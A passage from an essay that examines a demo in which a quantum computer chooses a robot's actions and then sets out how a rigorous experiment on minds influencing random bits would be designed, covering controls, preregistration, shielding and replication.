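New Atlas' *'Spark of Life' demo puts quantum chips in control of AI robot* describes a demonstration at a private conference in 2025. A small four-legged robot sent webcam images to a D-Wave quantum computer. About twice a second, the computer measured five qubits, each as 0 or 1, and the result selected one of 32 actions. Gildert said she was not claiming that the robot was conscious.

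Nirvanic planned to record a million choices made with the quantum computer and compare them with choices from a classical simulation. At two choices a second, this would take about six days. Each action would come up about 31,000 times if all were equally likely, so the company could reliably detect a change of about 3 percent in how often the robot chose any one action. New Atlas reported no results.

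The two versions will probably differ anyway, because real qubits have errors and biases that an ideal simulation leaves out. The quantum robot may turn left too often, for example, because one qubit favors 0. Gildert would treat a consistent difference as worth following up, and would then check whether it helped the robot learn faster. That would be more informative, but a biased source can also help or hinder learning, so the simulation would need the same biases as the hardware, as in the 2021 study of starting weights.

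Gildert also hopes that consciousness is quantum, because people could then switch a robot's consciousness on and off. This idea has the same problem as Aaronson's gerbil, since the robot would lose consciousness if someone replaced its quantum computer with a simulation that chose actions just as well.

### What a decisive test would need

Levin's chess experiment is the best starting point, because the program ranks its moves before the bit arrives. The most important change would be to have a second random source, independent of the generator, determine before each turn whether a 1 or a 0 allows the better move. Suppose a faulty generator produces 50.1 percent 1s. With Levin's fixed rule, the program would appear to influence one bit in a thousand. With the randomized rule, it would get its better move half the time, as expected by chance.

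The experimenters would register one measure in advance, the share of turns on which the program got its better move. Entropy and chi-square tests could reveal a broken generator, but their results would not count as success.

They would also fix the number of turns. They would need about a billion for a 90 percent chance of detecting an influence as small as PEAR's at five standard deviations. A simple game that made 10,000 decisions a second could finish in 28 hours. A believer might object, as Radin and colleagues did about the human experiments, that a mind has more influence over a few important decisions than over many trivial ones. In that case the plan should specify which decisions are important and how large an effect is expected. Detecting an influence of one percentage point would take only about 100,000 turns.

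A useful test would compare runs with fresh quantum bits, bits recorded earlier from the same generator, and pseudorandom bits. The recorded bits are the better control because they share the generator's biases. The pseudorandom bits would still be useful if anyone claimed, as Schmidt did, that a mind can influence a recording. A computer would mix short blocks of all three in random order, so that a change in temperature or an aging component affected them equally. Analysts would see only coded labels until they had finished.

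A program can also influence a generator in an ordinary way. A busy processor draws more current and gives off more heat, and a generator powered through the computer's USB port may respond to both. Levin says his programs had no electrical means of affecting the bits, but he describes no test of this. The generator should have its own battery and shielding, and send its bits through an optical fiber that carries nothing back.

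The influence of the experimenters' own minds would be harder to exclude. Hiding the meaning of each bit would stop them from wishing for a 1, but a goal-oriented influence of the kind Schmidt described would only require them to hope for a positive result. A second laboratory, preferably one that expected no effect, should therefore repeat the experiment with its own generator and code. Both laboratories should publish every bit, whatever the outcome.

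If a billion turns showed no effect, that would rule out a steady influence by that program larger than about three bits in 100,000. The program might still have a mind that does not affect the generator.
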